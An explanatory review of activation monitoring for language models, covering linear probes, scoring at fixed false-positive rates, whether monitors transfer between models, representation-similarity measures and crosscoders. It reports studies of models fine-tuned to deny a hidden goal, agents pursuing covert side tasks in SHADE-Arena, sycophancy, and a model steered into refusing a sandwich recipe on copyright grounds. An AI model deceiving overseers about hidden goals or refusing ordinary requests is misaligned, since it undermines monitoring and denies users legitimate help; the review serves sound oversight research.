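# Can one monitor read the concepts of many language models, or does each model need its own?

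## What a monitor reads inside a model, and the claim that each model needs its own

Activation monitoring means supervising a large language model by reading the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. From those numbers, a monitor reports on a concept, which may be a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, or a property of the model's own state, such as whether its answer contradicts what it would say if nobody pressed it. Developers use such monitors to catch misuse, and researchers test them as detectors of lying and sabotage. Most monitors serve a single model. Building a new one for each model means repeated work, because developers keep replacing and updating their models. Whether one monitor can serve several models depends partly on how far separately trained models encode the same things in compatible ways.

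### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, usually written h. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares models whose activations hold between 2,048 numbers (Qwen2.5-3B) and 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B).

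Concepts tend to show up as directions in the space of those numbers (activation space), and a single number rarely means anything by itself. For example, subtracting the average activations for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones gives one such direction. New activations that lie further along it are more likely to come from harmful requests.

A linear probe turns this into a classifier. It has one weight per number in the activation, collected in a vector w, and a constant b, and it computes

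score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose activations had only two entries, and training on labelled examples had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A request for malware with activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A request for a recipe with activation (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the malware and passes the recipe.

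Probes began as research tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), places their heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether sentence length or syntactic categories could be recovered from a layer. The survey also warns against reading too much into the presence of information in a network. This warning applies to monitors too. A probe for harmful intent may have learned to detect the vocabulary of hacking instead, in which case it could flag a security student's harmless question.

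### Scoring a monitor

Most of the literature reports AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it is convenient for comparing monitors, but it is a poor guide to running one because an operator has to pick a threshold. Operators need to know recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of true cases the monitor catches when the threshold lets, say, 1% of harmless examples trigger it. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms a day.

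The two measures can differ widely for the same probe. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a linear probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. If moving a probe to another model raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore uses that rate as its main measure.

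### What a reader of the text would miss

The obvious alternative is to have another language model judge the transcript. This works for many purposes because the transcript contains the evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which only someone with knowledge of the particular model could identify.

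The researchers' clearest introspective case uses two fine-tuned models that both deny having a hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader cannot tell from the text which model is lying. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A related experiment used one model trained to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, and only 2% of its denials to free users, for whom the goal was arguably not active.

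The probe's results were less even on the other models with hidden goals. Its AUROC fell to about 0.82 for two and to 0.63 for a third, though the researchers give evidence that the third model did not hold the goal in the context of the test. The model's probabilities for admitting or denying the lie when asked, a much simpler signal, did as well as the probe over the whole set (median AUROC 0.913, against 0.908). That signal also comes from inside the watched model, so it supports giving monitors access to the model more than it supports using probes in particular.

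Reading activations has a smaller advantage where the misbehaviour is visible, and the size of that advantage depends on the measure. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden side task, the best probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, their best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged more of the steps taken after the side task had begun than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points across SHADE-Arena and a second, similar test.

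### The claim that every model needs a new monitor

Bakker and Louizos, who go on to argue for portable monitors, give the standard reason why each monitor has been used with only one model, which is that its decision rule is written in that model's coordinates. In the two-number example, suppose a second model encodes exactly the same information with the two entries in the opposite order. The malware request now has activation (0.5, 1.5) and scores −1.5; the recipe has (1, 0.5) and scores 0.5. The old probe lets the malware request through and flags the recipe, although a probe with weights (−1, 2) would work as well on the new model as the old one did on the first. If the two models have activations of different lengths, the old probe cannot even compute a score. Models can also differ in other ways, some of which are harder to repair.

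The claim is that a monitor is specific to one model's internal space, so every new model needs a new monitor. People often say that a monitor must be "trained on the model", but this phrase has at least three meanings.

A model's "own" monitor can mean one trained on that model's activations. An ordinary probe fits this description, wherever its labels came from. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, almost none of them written by the models they probed, with labels that can be determined from the transcript alone. This let them use the same labels for all nine models, though they trained separate probes for each.

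A model's "own" monitor can mean one that started as a copy of the watched model's weights. Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions, in words, about activations inserted into their input. They usually start as a copy of the watched model and also train on its activations, so a good result does not show which of the two was responsible. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates these factors by starting every oracle from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and changing only the model that supplies the training activations.

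It can also mean that the labels record what the watched model did. Bakker and Louizos train some probes to predict the correct answer to a trivia question, which is the same for every model, and others to predict the option the model is about to choose, which varies by model. For their safety probes, they have each model write its own replies and use a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to mark each reply as safe or unsafe.

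Monitors combine these properties in almost any way. The probe in *AgentDecept* reads activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processes transcripts of Gemini agents, so it monitors one model's behaviour through another model's activations. By contrast, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) attaches its monitors to the watched model and trains them on labels of that model's behaviour. If such a monitor outperforms a portable probe, the cause might be the weights, the activations or better labels. Only the first two would support the claim that a monitor has to be built from the model it watches or from that model's activations.

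### What it takes to rebuild a probe in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to answer the user, and running a probe on them takes less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a language model to read the same prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, the other large developer with a published design, pairs a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier, and reports better robustness than the classifier alone at a hundredth of the compute.

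Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probe on only 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts and 1,206 short harmless ones. The validation and test sets are much larger, with about 68,000 examples in total. They include security questions that resemble attacks, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, jailbreaks, and prompts padded with source code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They then chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

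The results on long prompts show why so much checking was necessary. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because averaging over a large code base dilutes the signal from one malicious sentence. A redesigned probe that uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3.0% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

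A successor model would not require redoing all of this work, because most of the labels describe the prompt and would still apply. The activations, probe weights and thresholds would need to be recomputed. One test set would also need new labels, since it counts a disguised attack as successful only if Gemini's response was harmful. Smaller changes to a model can require the same work. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning often makes old probes stale, although storing a model's weights at lower precision mostly leaves them intact.

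### Degrees of customisation

Several designs fall between reusing a monitor unchanged and building one out of the watched model, and they differ in how much of the monitor they fit to each new model.

| What the new model gets | Labels needed for fitting | Compute for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the old monitor runs unchanged | None | None |
| A pass over reference examples | None | Forward passes over 300 to 600 examples (Bakker and Louizos) |
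| A linear adapter | None, if matched text is enough | 3,000 training steps on a small map |
| A LoRA | Depends on the task; about 1 million examples for a general activation oracle | 10 to 90 GPU-hours in published cases |
| A fully fine-tuned copy | As for a LoRA | Updates to every weight of the model |

A monitor can run unchanged on a new model only if that model's activations have the same shape as the old model's, which in practice means the two models are related. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, applies each oracle, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the model that oracle was trained on.

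The reference-example design describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of texts, so the monitor doesn't use the model's native coordinates. An adapter instead learns to translate those coordinates. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect each model to a shared space of 3,072 dimensions through one linear map in each direction. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the two maps have about 25 million parameters. Fitting them requires only unlabelled text that has been run through all the models, and performance levels off at around 10,000 text positions. These figures apply to models that pass an initial compatibility test, which checks whether a simple linear map can match a candidate's activations to those of a reference model. The candidates fell into two groups, with at least 90% correct matches or at most 5%.

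LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a whole language model while training only a small number of parameters. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the thin dimension) of 64, the correction has about 524,000 parameters, one thirty-second of the original's 16.8 million. *Activation Oracles* reports training times of 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so it requires storing a second model. Running costs rise steeply for both designs because the monitor is itself a language model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service.

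The labels column leaves out the labels needed for validation. Bakker and Louizos need no labels from the new model to move a probe, but they do need them to check whether the move worked, and they report failures even on models where a freshly trained probe detects the property well. An operator also has to set a threshold on the new model's scores. In the Gemini project, the test and validation data outnumbered the training data by more than twenty to one, so a method that removes only the need for training labels leaves most of the labelling to be done. How much work that takes depends on the concept. If it is a property of the prompt, an operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model. But the old labels may be wrong for the new model if the concept is a property of the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is lying, and collecting new ones can require careful questioning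 of the model or knowledge of its training.

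## Four ways a concept can differ between two models

How much of an old monitor a developer can keep depends on how the new model differs from the old one. The new model may hold the same information in different coordinates. It may have a different geometry, so that texts whose activations were close together in the old model are far apart in the new one. It may draw different distinctions, merging two concepts the old model kept separate, splitting one into several, or lacking a concept altogether. Or it may represent the concept in the same way but give it a different value on the same input, as when one model has learned the answer to a question and the other has not. Two models can differ in several of these ways at once, and the differences require different repairs to the monitor.

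### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each of model A's activations has only two numbers. When the model deceives someone, the activation is (1, 0), and when it plays a fictional character, the activation is (0, 1). A monitor has to tell these apart because a character in a story can say false things without anyone being deceived. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) and no constant term gives deception a score of 1 and role-play a score of −1.

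Model B is model A with the whole space rotated by 90 degrees. Deception is now at (0, 1) and role-play at (−1, 0). The unchanged probe scores both at −1, so it misses every deception. Rotating the probe the same way gives weights of (1, 1), which again score deception at 1 and role-play at −1. Anyone who knows the rotation can repair the probe without new labels.

Models are likely to differ in this way because training often does not determine the coordinates. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show why for a model whose last step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W. If V is any invertible matrix, a model with activations Vh and final matrix WV⁻¹ produces exactly the same outputs. Two training runs can therefore learn the same task from the same data and end up with different activations. The researchers trained a small linear network with plain gradient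 descent and compared 48 pairs of runs at each sample size. No pair matched closely in geometry, however much data the runs had. With weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, the runs matched reliably with about 4,000 or more examples.

The matrix V can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Stretching changes the distances between texts, but a linear map can undo it exactly, so for monitoring it counts as a difference in coordinates.

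Model C puts both deception and role-play at (1, 0). A probe always gives identical activations identical scores, so no choice of weights can separate the two concepts. Translating C's activations into A's coordinates doesn't help, because identical activations have identical translations. A developer would have to try another layer or read the text.

Showing a difference in geometry takes more than two points. Suppose model A also puts ordinary honest text at (0, 0) and covert deception, where the model uses a role-play as cover for deceiving the user, at (1, 1). A probe for deception can then use the first number alone, with a threshold of 0.5. Model D puts honest text, open deception and role-play at the same points as A, but puts covert deception at (0.2, 0.2), close to honest text. No linear map, even with a constant added, takes all four of D's points to A's. The best one by least squares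 gives honest text a first number of 0.33, open deception 1.11, role-play 0.11 and covert deception 0.44. With the threshold still at 0.5, the translated probe misses the covert deception, though a new probe trained on D would catch it by flagging any first number above 0.1. The translated probe's AUROC is still 1.0, because it scores both kinds of deception above both kinds of harmless text.

A concept's value can differ between two models even when everything else about the concept matches. Suppose A and B both have a direction for "my answer is wrong", and a developer knows exactly how to translate between them. A correctly answers a question about which of two rivers is longer, and B gets it wrong. A correctly translated probe still gives the right reading for B, because it reads B's own activation. But a label collected from A is wrong for B on this question. An adapter trained to reproduce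 A's activations from B's on the same text has a related problem, because its training target represents "right" where B's activation represents "wrong".

### Measuring how similar two models are

Comparing activations number by number would make A and B look different although they hold the same information. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, avoids this by comparing the relations between texts. The first step is to run the same n texts through both models and subtract each model's average activation. For each model, one then fills in an n-by-n table with the dot product of every text's activation with every other's. If K and L are the two tables, then

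CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the tables when each is treated as one long vector.

Both tables are n by n regardless of the activations' length, so CKA can compare models of different widths. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that the score runs from 0 to 1 and that rotating or uniformly rescaling one model's activations does not change it. When the four kinds of text are equally common, A and B have a CKA of 1, while A and D have a CKA of 0.69. Uneven stretching lowers the score, so a low CKA may reflect a difference that a linear adapter could remove.

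The naive estimate is too high when activations are wide and texts are few. Every text resembles itself, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal even if the models have nothing in common. Shi and colleagues give the size of the effect. If one shuffles the texts of one model so that the pairs no longer match, the average CKA is

√(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

where P is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. (It equals the squared sum of the table's diagonal divided by the sum of all its squared entries.) With 1,024 texts and an effective dimension of 200 in both models, mismatched pairs score about 0.20. The debiased estimate leaves out the diagonals and corrects the remaining sums, which brings the average for shuffled pairs to zero. With 1,024 texts, chance typically moves the debiased score by only about 0.001.

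A permutation test does the same job for any similarity measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the pairing many times (200 in their synthetic tests) and recompute the score each time. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

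Searching over layers inflates scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 32-layer models, that is the highest of 1,024 scores. Gröger and colleagues found that this maximum rises with the number of layers even for random numbers. They correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled pairing and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

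A developer who wants to move a monitor can test more directly by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measuring its error on texts left out of the fitting. Testing on new texts is essential because a map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has enough weights to reproduce the activations for a few thousand training texts almost perfectly, even if the models have nothing in common.

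The direction of the map also matters. A linear map from A to C fits perfectly because it only has to send both concepts to (1, 0). A map from C to A can at best send both to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which the original probe scores at 0. Using an old probe on a new model requires translating the new model's activations into the old model's space, so a good fit in the opposite direction doesn't show that the probe will work.

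All of these scores average over many concepts, so a failure on one concept barely changes them. Suppose a model encodes 100 equally common concepts along 100 perpendicular directions, and a second model is identical except that it encodes two of the concepts along the same direction. The CKA between the models is 0.99, and a linear map from the second to the first explains 99% of the variance. If those two concepts are deception and role-play, no probe on the second model can tell them apart, as the developer needs it to. Safety monitors often look for rare concepts, which affect the average even less.

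### Are models converging?

If models represented the world more similarly as they improved, sharing monitors between them would become easier. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and texts to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of the real world.

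Their main measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the inputs with the nearest activations in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. They then compared language models with vision models by giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the vision models the matching images. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, although many of the vision models had never been trained on text.

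Huh and colleagues propose three causes. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world, certain learners trained on images and on text would arrive at the same similarities between events. The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event and loses no information about it, which is not true of a short caption. Consistent with this, more detailed captions gave higher alignment in their experiments.

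The measured agreement was still low. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, meaning the models shared between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models. They expect convergence only among models that are built for many tasks and have access to the same information.

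Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using their permutation test. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, they found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

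Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of that conclusion. They point out that the correction for searching over layers subtracts a threshold that depends heavily on the layers with the largest effective dimension. That dimension can grow with model size, raising the threshold, so the correction can remove a real upward trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, CKA's trend kept its direction after correction in all four families tested. But another reasonable way of preprocessing the activations reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap in one family, BLOOMZ. Two of the families also had only three model sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Whether overall geometry converges therefore remains unsettled.

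Neighbour overlap is hard to interpret because it depends on how many inputs one compares. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models, counting ten neighbours, fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Part of the fall occurs because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection, so the models have to agree on finer differences. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so relative to chance the measured overlap rose from roughly 2 times to 14 times.

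The same experiment also compared copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, which is closer to the problem monitors face. The overlap between these copies hardly changed as the collection grew. Two language models processing the same text probably have more in common than a language model and a vision model, so monitors may transfer between language models better than the debate over vision and language suggests. However, the copies also shared an architecture and a size, which two models from different developers usually don't.

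Convergence would help some monitor designs more than others. If models matched only in which texts they place near each other, a linear translation could still distort the distances on which a probe's threshold depends. The reference-example design could also fail, because it uses the actual angles between activations and not just their order. Even if models converged strongly on average, one could still merge two concepts an operator cares about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects more broadly that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

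### Finding concepts that only one model has

Several methods look for the concepts on which two models differ. The clearest controlled tests come from vision models, where researchers can look at the images behind each concept. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, which breaks a model's activations for one class of images into ten recurring patterns, or concepts. It then trains a sparse linear regression to predict from the second model's activations how strongly each concept appears in each image. If the prediction correlates well with the true strength, the second model has the information too.

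To check the method, the researchers trained two networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck species, so it helped identify that species. In the second network's data, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it was useless for telling them apart. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, but predictions of that concept from the second network's activations had a similarity of about zero. Two other concepts they checked remained highly similar. The second network was also trained on many pictures with pink squares, so the difference came from whether the square was useful in training, not whether it was present.

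Among widely used vision models, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some that mattered to one model's decisions were poorly represented in the other. One network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. A regression that predicted this concept from the other network's activations gave values that were too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. A probe for people lifting weights might detect gym equipment instead if it were moved between these two models.

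RSVC extracts concepts from each model separately, which makes small differences easy to miss. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni et al., 2025) introduces a method, RDX, that searches directly for inputs that one model groups together and the other doesn't. For every image, RDX ranks all the other images by distance in each model. It then compares the rankings, giving most weight to images that are close in at least one model, and collects groups that are close in the first model and far apart in the second. If one model separates circles from squares and another mixes them, RDX can pick out the circles and squares while ignoring triangles that both models group equally well. An optional first step fits a linear map to align the models' representations more closely, so that differences in coordinates don't show up as differences in concepts.

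RDX compared two versions of the same network, saved at different stages of training on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. The earlier version was 94% accurate and the later one 98%. A standard method that extracts concepts from each version separately produced nearly identical sets of example images, because it shows the clearest examples and the versions differed on the unclear ones. RDX found groups of images that the earlier version treated as similar and the later version separated. Ambiguous cases matter for monitors too, since a probe that correctly classifies obvious lies and obvious fiction may fail on a lie told within a story.

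In language models, researchers mostly use learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. A universal sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary for several models at once, so researchers can compare the same feature across them. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that this autoencoder needs retraining for each new model and dataset.

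A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to pairs of models. It combines the two models' activations on the same text into one set of feature strengths, then reconstructs each model's activation from those strengths with a separate set of directions. If feature i has direction a_i in model A and b_i in model B, its relative norm is

‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

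A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only model A uses it. Until 2026, published uses of crosscoders compared a model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models with different architectures.

The standard crosscoder was poor at finding differences because its training rewards features that help reconstruct both models. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from helping to reconstruct the other. On synthetic data with known answers, this version found more of the concepts unique to one model, but generally also produced more false positives.

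The method found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying its feature made it respond with propaganda, and suppressing the feature led to a more truthful answer. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance.

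As a separate check, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to translate each feature, and tested whether the translated feature changed the second model's behaviour in the same way. All the features just described received the highest score for being specific to one model.

These results only partly support the claim that models differ in their concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" refers to the representation. Llama may well be able to describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions, even though it has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's feature. The researchers' check also tested whether a translated direction could change behaviour, whereas a monitor only needs to read activations. A new probe on Llama might still detect pro-government propaganda accurately.

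The method also can't measure how much two models differ overall, because the researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve for each. Most of the features it marked as exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also varied between training runs. In three runs with the same settings but different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice.

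The same crosscoder also provided evidence that models share concepts. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found without the crosscoder, and translated it through the models' shared features. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced very similar flattery. The two models can therefore have compatible representations of sycophancy but incompatible ones of political alignment, so a developer would have to check each concept separately before moving a monitor from one model to the other.

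Crosscoders are less suited to differences in value. A shared feature has one strength for both models on each piece of text, so it cannot be strong in a model that answers incorrectly and weak in one that answers correctly. This difference can only appear as a reconstruction error or as a feature attributed to one model, even if both models represent "my answer is wrong" in the same way. Testing for differences in value requires inputs on which the correct label differs between the models.

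## How to test whether a monitor tells two concepts apart

The correct labels for two models usually match on most inputs, so a monitor can be wrong on every input where they differ and still get a good overall score. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and a monitor has to report which of B's answers are wrong. The models are both right or both wrong on 900 questions, and only one is right on the other 100. One monitor reproduces A's labels exactly. Another reads B's activations and is correct 92% of the time, whether or not the two models' labels match.

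| Monitor | All 1,000 questions | 900 agreements | 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces A's labels | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads B imperfectly | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The second monitor looks only two points better overall, even though the first contains no information about B. Scoring the monitors separately on the 100 questions, which form the disagreement set, reveals the difference. AUROC on this set also reveals it, because every label is the opposite of A's and a monitor that ranks A's errors perfectly therefore gets an AUROC of 0.

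In the same way, a test set can fail to distinguish two concepts within one model. If 95% of its false statements are lies and 5% are lines of fiction, a detector of false statements will look like a good detector of lies.

### Choosing the contrast and the labels

A useful test checks for the specific confusion that would hurt the operator. Testing whether a probe separates deception from role-play requires negative examples in which the model says equally false things in character, on similar topics and at similar length. If the negatives were ordinary honest conversation, a probe that detected fiction or falsehood instead of deception would also pass.

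If a concept concerns the watched model's own state, its labels have to come from that model's behaviour, and careless grading of the behaviour can create a false signal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions to reasoning problems and probes predicted which conclusions were correct. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while strict grading by two language-model judges counted 5.5%. Because a keyword label depends partly on the answer's wording, anything in the activations that tracks wording will predict it, and the resulting false signal survived transfer tests.

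Where possible, a test should keep the text the same while the label changes. One example is the two fine-tuned models that both deny having a hidden goal, though only one has it. Another is a question that A answers correctly and B doesn't. But the question can still contain clues about the label. If A is better than B at geography, someone who reads only a geography question can guess that A got it right.

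### Crossing the training model with the test model

The next step is to train one monitor on each model and run both monitors on both models, through an adapter if the activations differ in shape. The result is a two-by-two table. These invented figures are accuracies on a disagreement set:

| | Run on A, scored on A's labels | Run on B, scored on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 92% | 85% |
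| Trained on B | 83% | 92% |

Here the monitor trained on A mostly works on B, and training on B instead would gain seven points. If the monitor had only learned which questions A gets wrong, it would give the same output on each question whichever model's activations it received. Every output that is right for A would then be wrong for B, and the monitor would have scored 8% on B. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the monitor might be unable to read B's coordinates, which a better adapter could fix, or B might lack the concept.

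Comparisons should run down a column, where only the monitor changes and the questions and labels stay the same. Both columns matter, because a monitor built on a stronger model may do better in both. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports this pattern for models fine-tuned to predict behaviour, with Qwen predicting Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. But it found an own-model advantage on one task for a different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself. Neither comparison inserted activations into the predicting model, so they test self-knowledge more than monitoring.

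The table is also easier to interpret if only one thing changes between cells. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used probes to identify the important steps in a model's reasoning. A probe trained on GPT-OSS was 78.3% accurate on that model. Probes trained on four other models, with those models' labels, reached only 53.9% to 61.6% on GPT-OSS's activations after alignment. The study concludes that the models encode importance differently. But the labels changed along with the activations, so the drop could also mean that the important steps differ between models.

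*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model may explain itself better than another model can simply because of its architecture, since it needs no alignment to read its own activations. This own-model advantage, even if clear, might be a reason for an operator to train an adapter, but it would not show that the monitor has to be a copy of the watched model.

### Baselines that could explain success

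The first baseline predicts the concept from the text. It can be a language model, but simple classifiers are often hard to beat. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, compares its probes with classifiers that use short character sequences, short word sequences, or 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. It also probes the average of the token vectors before the network processes them.

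In the experiment on written conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, outperformed the probes once the labels were accurate. With a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so a monitor could recognise a wrong answer by its appearance.

A text baseline should receive everything the model had processed by the time the monitor read its activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model reasoned, the probes were only slightly better than a word-frequency classifier given the prompt, but after it reasoned, they were far better than the classifier. *Why2Speak* presents this as evidence that new information about the decision appears during reasoning. That may be true, but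 the classifier didn't receive the reasoning, which could have stated some of that information explicitly.

A more demanding baseline runs the same text through a second model and trains a new probe on that model's activations to predict the watched model's labels. This probe can use whatever a capable model computes about the text, including how hard a question is, but not the watched model's activations. If it does as well as a probe on the watched model, the signal probably comes from the text.

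Retraining a probe on randomly shuffled labels tests for leaks in the experiment. The probe should score at chance on new examples, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the procedure. Shuffling labels only among texts from the same source group is more informative. It preserves each group's share of positives, so a probe that detected only the group would keep its score. *Represented but misread* shuffled labels this way and also kept whole groups out of the training data.

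*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for probes that predict whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

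The last baseline, the control task, measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label out of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing about the language connects the word to the label, so a probe can only learn the pairs by heart. They define a probe's selectivity as

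selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

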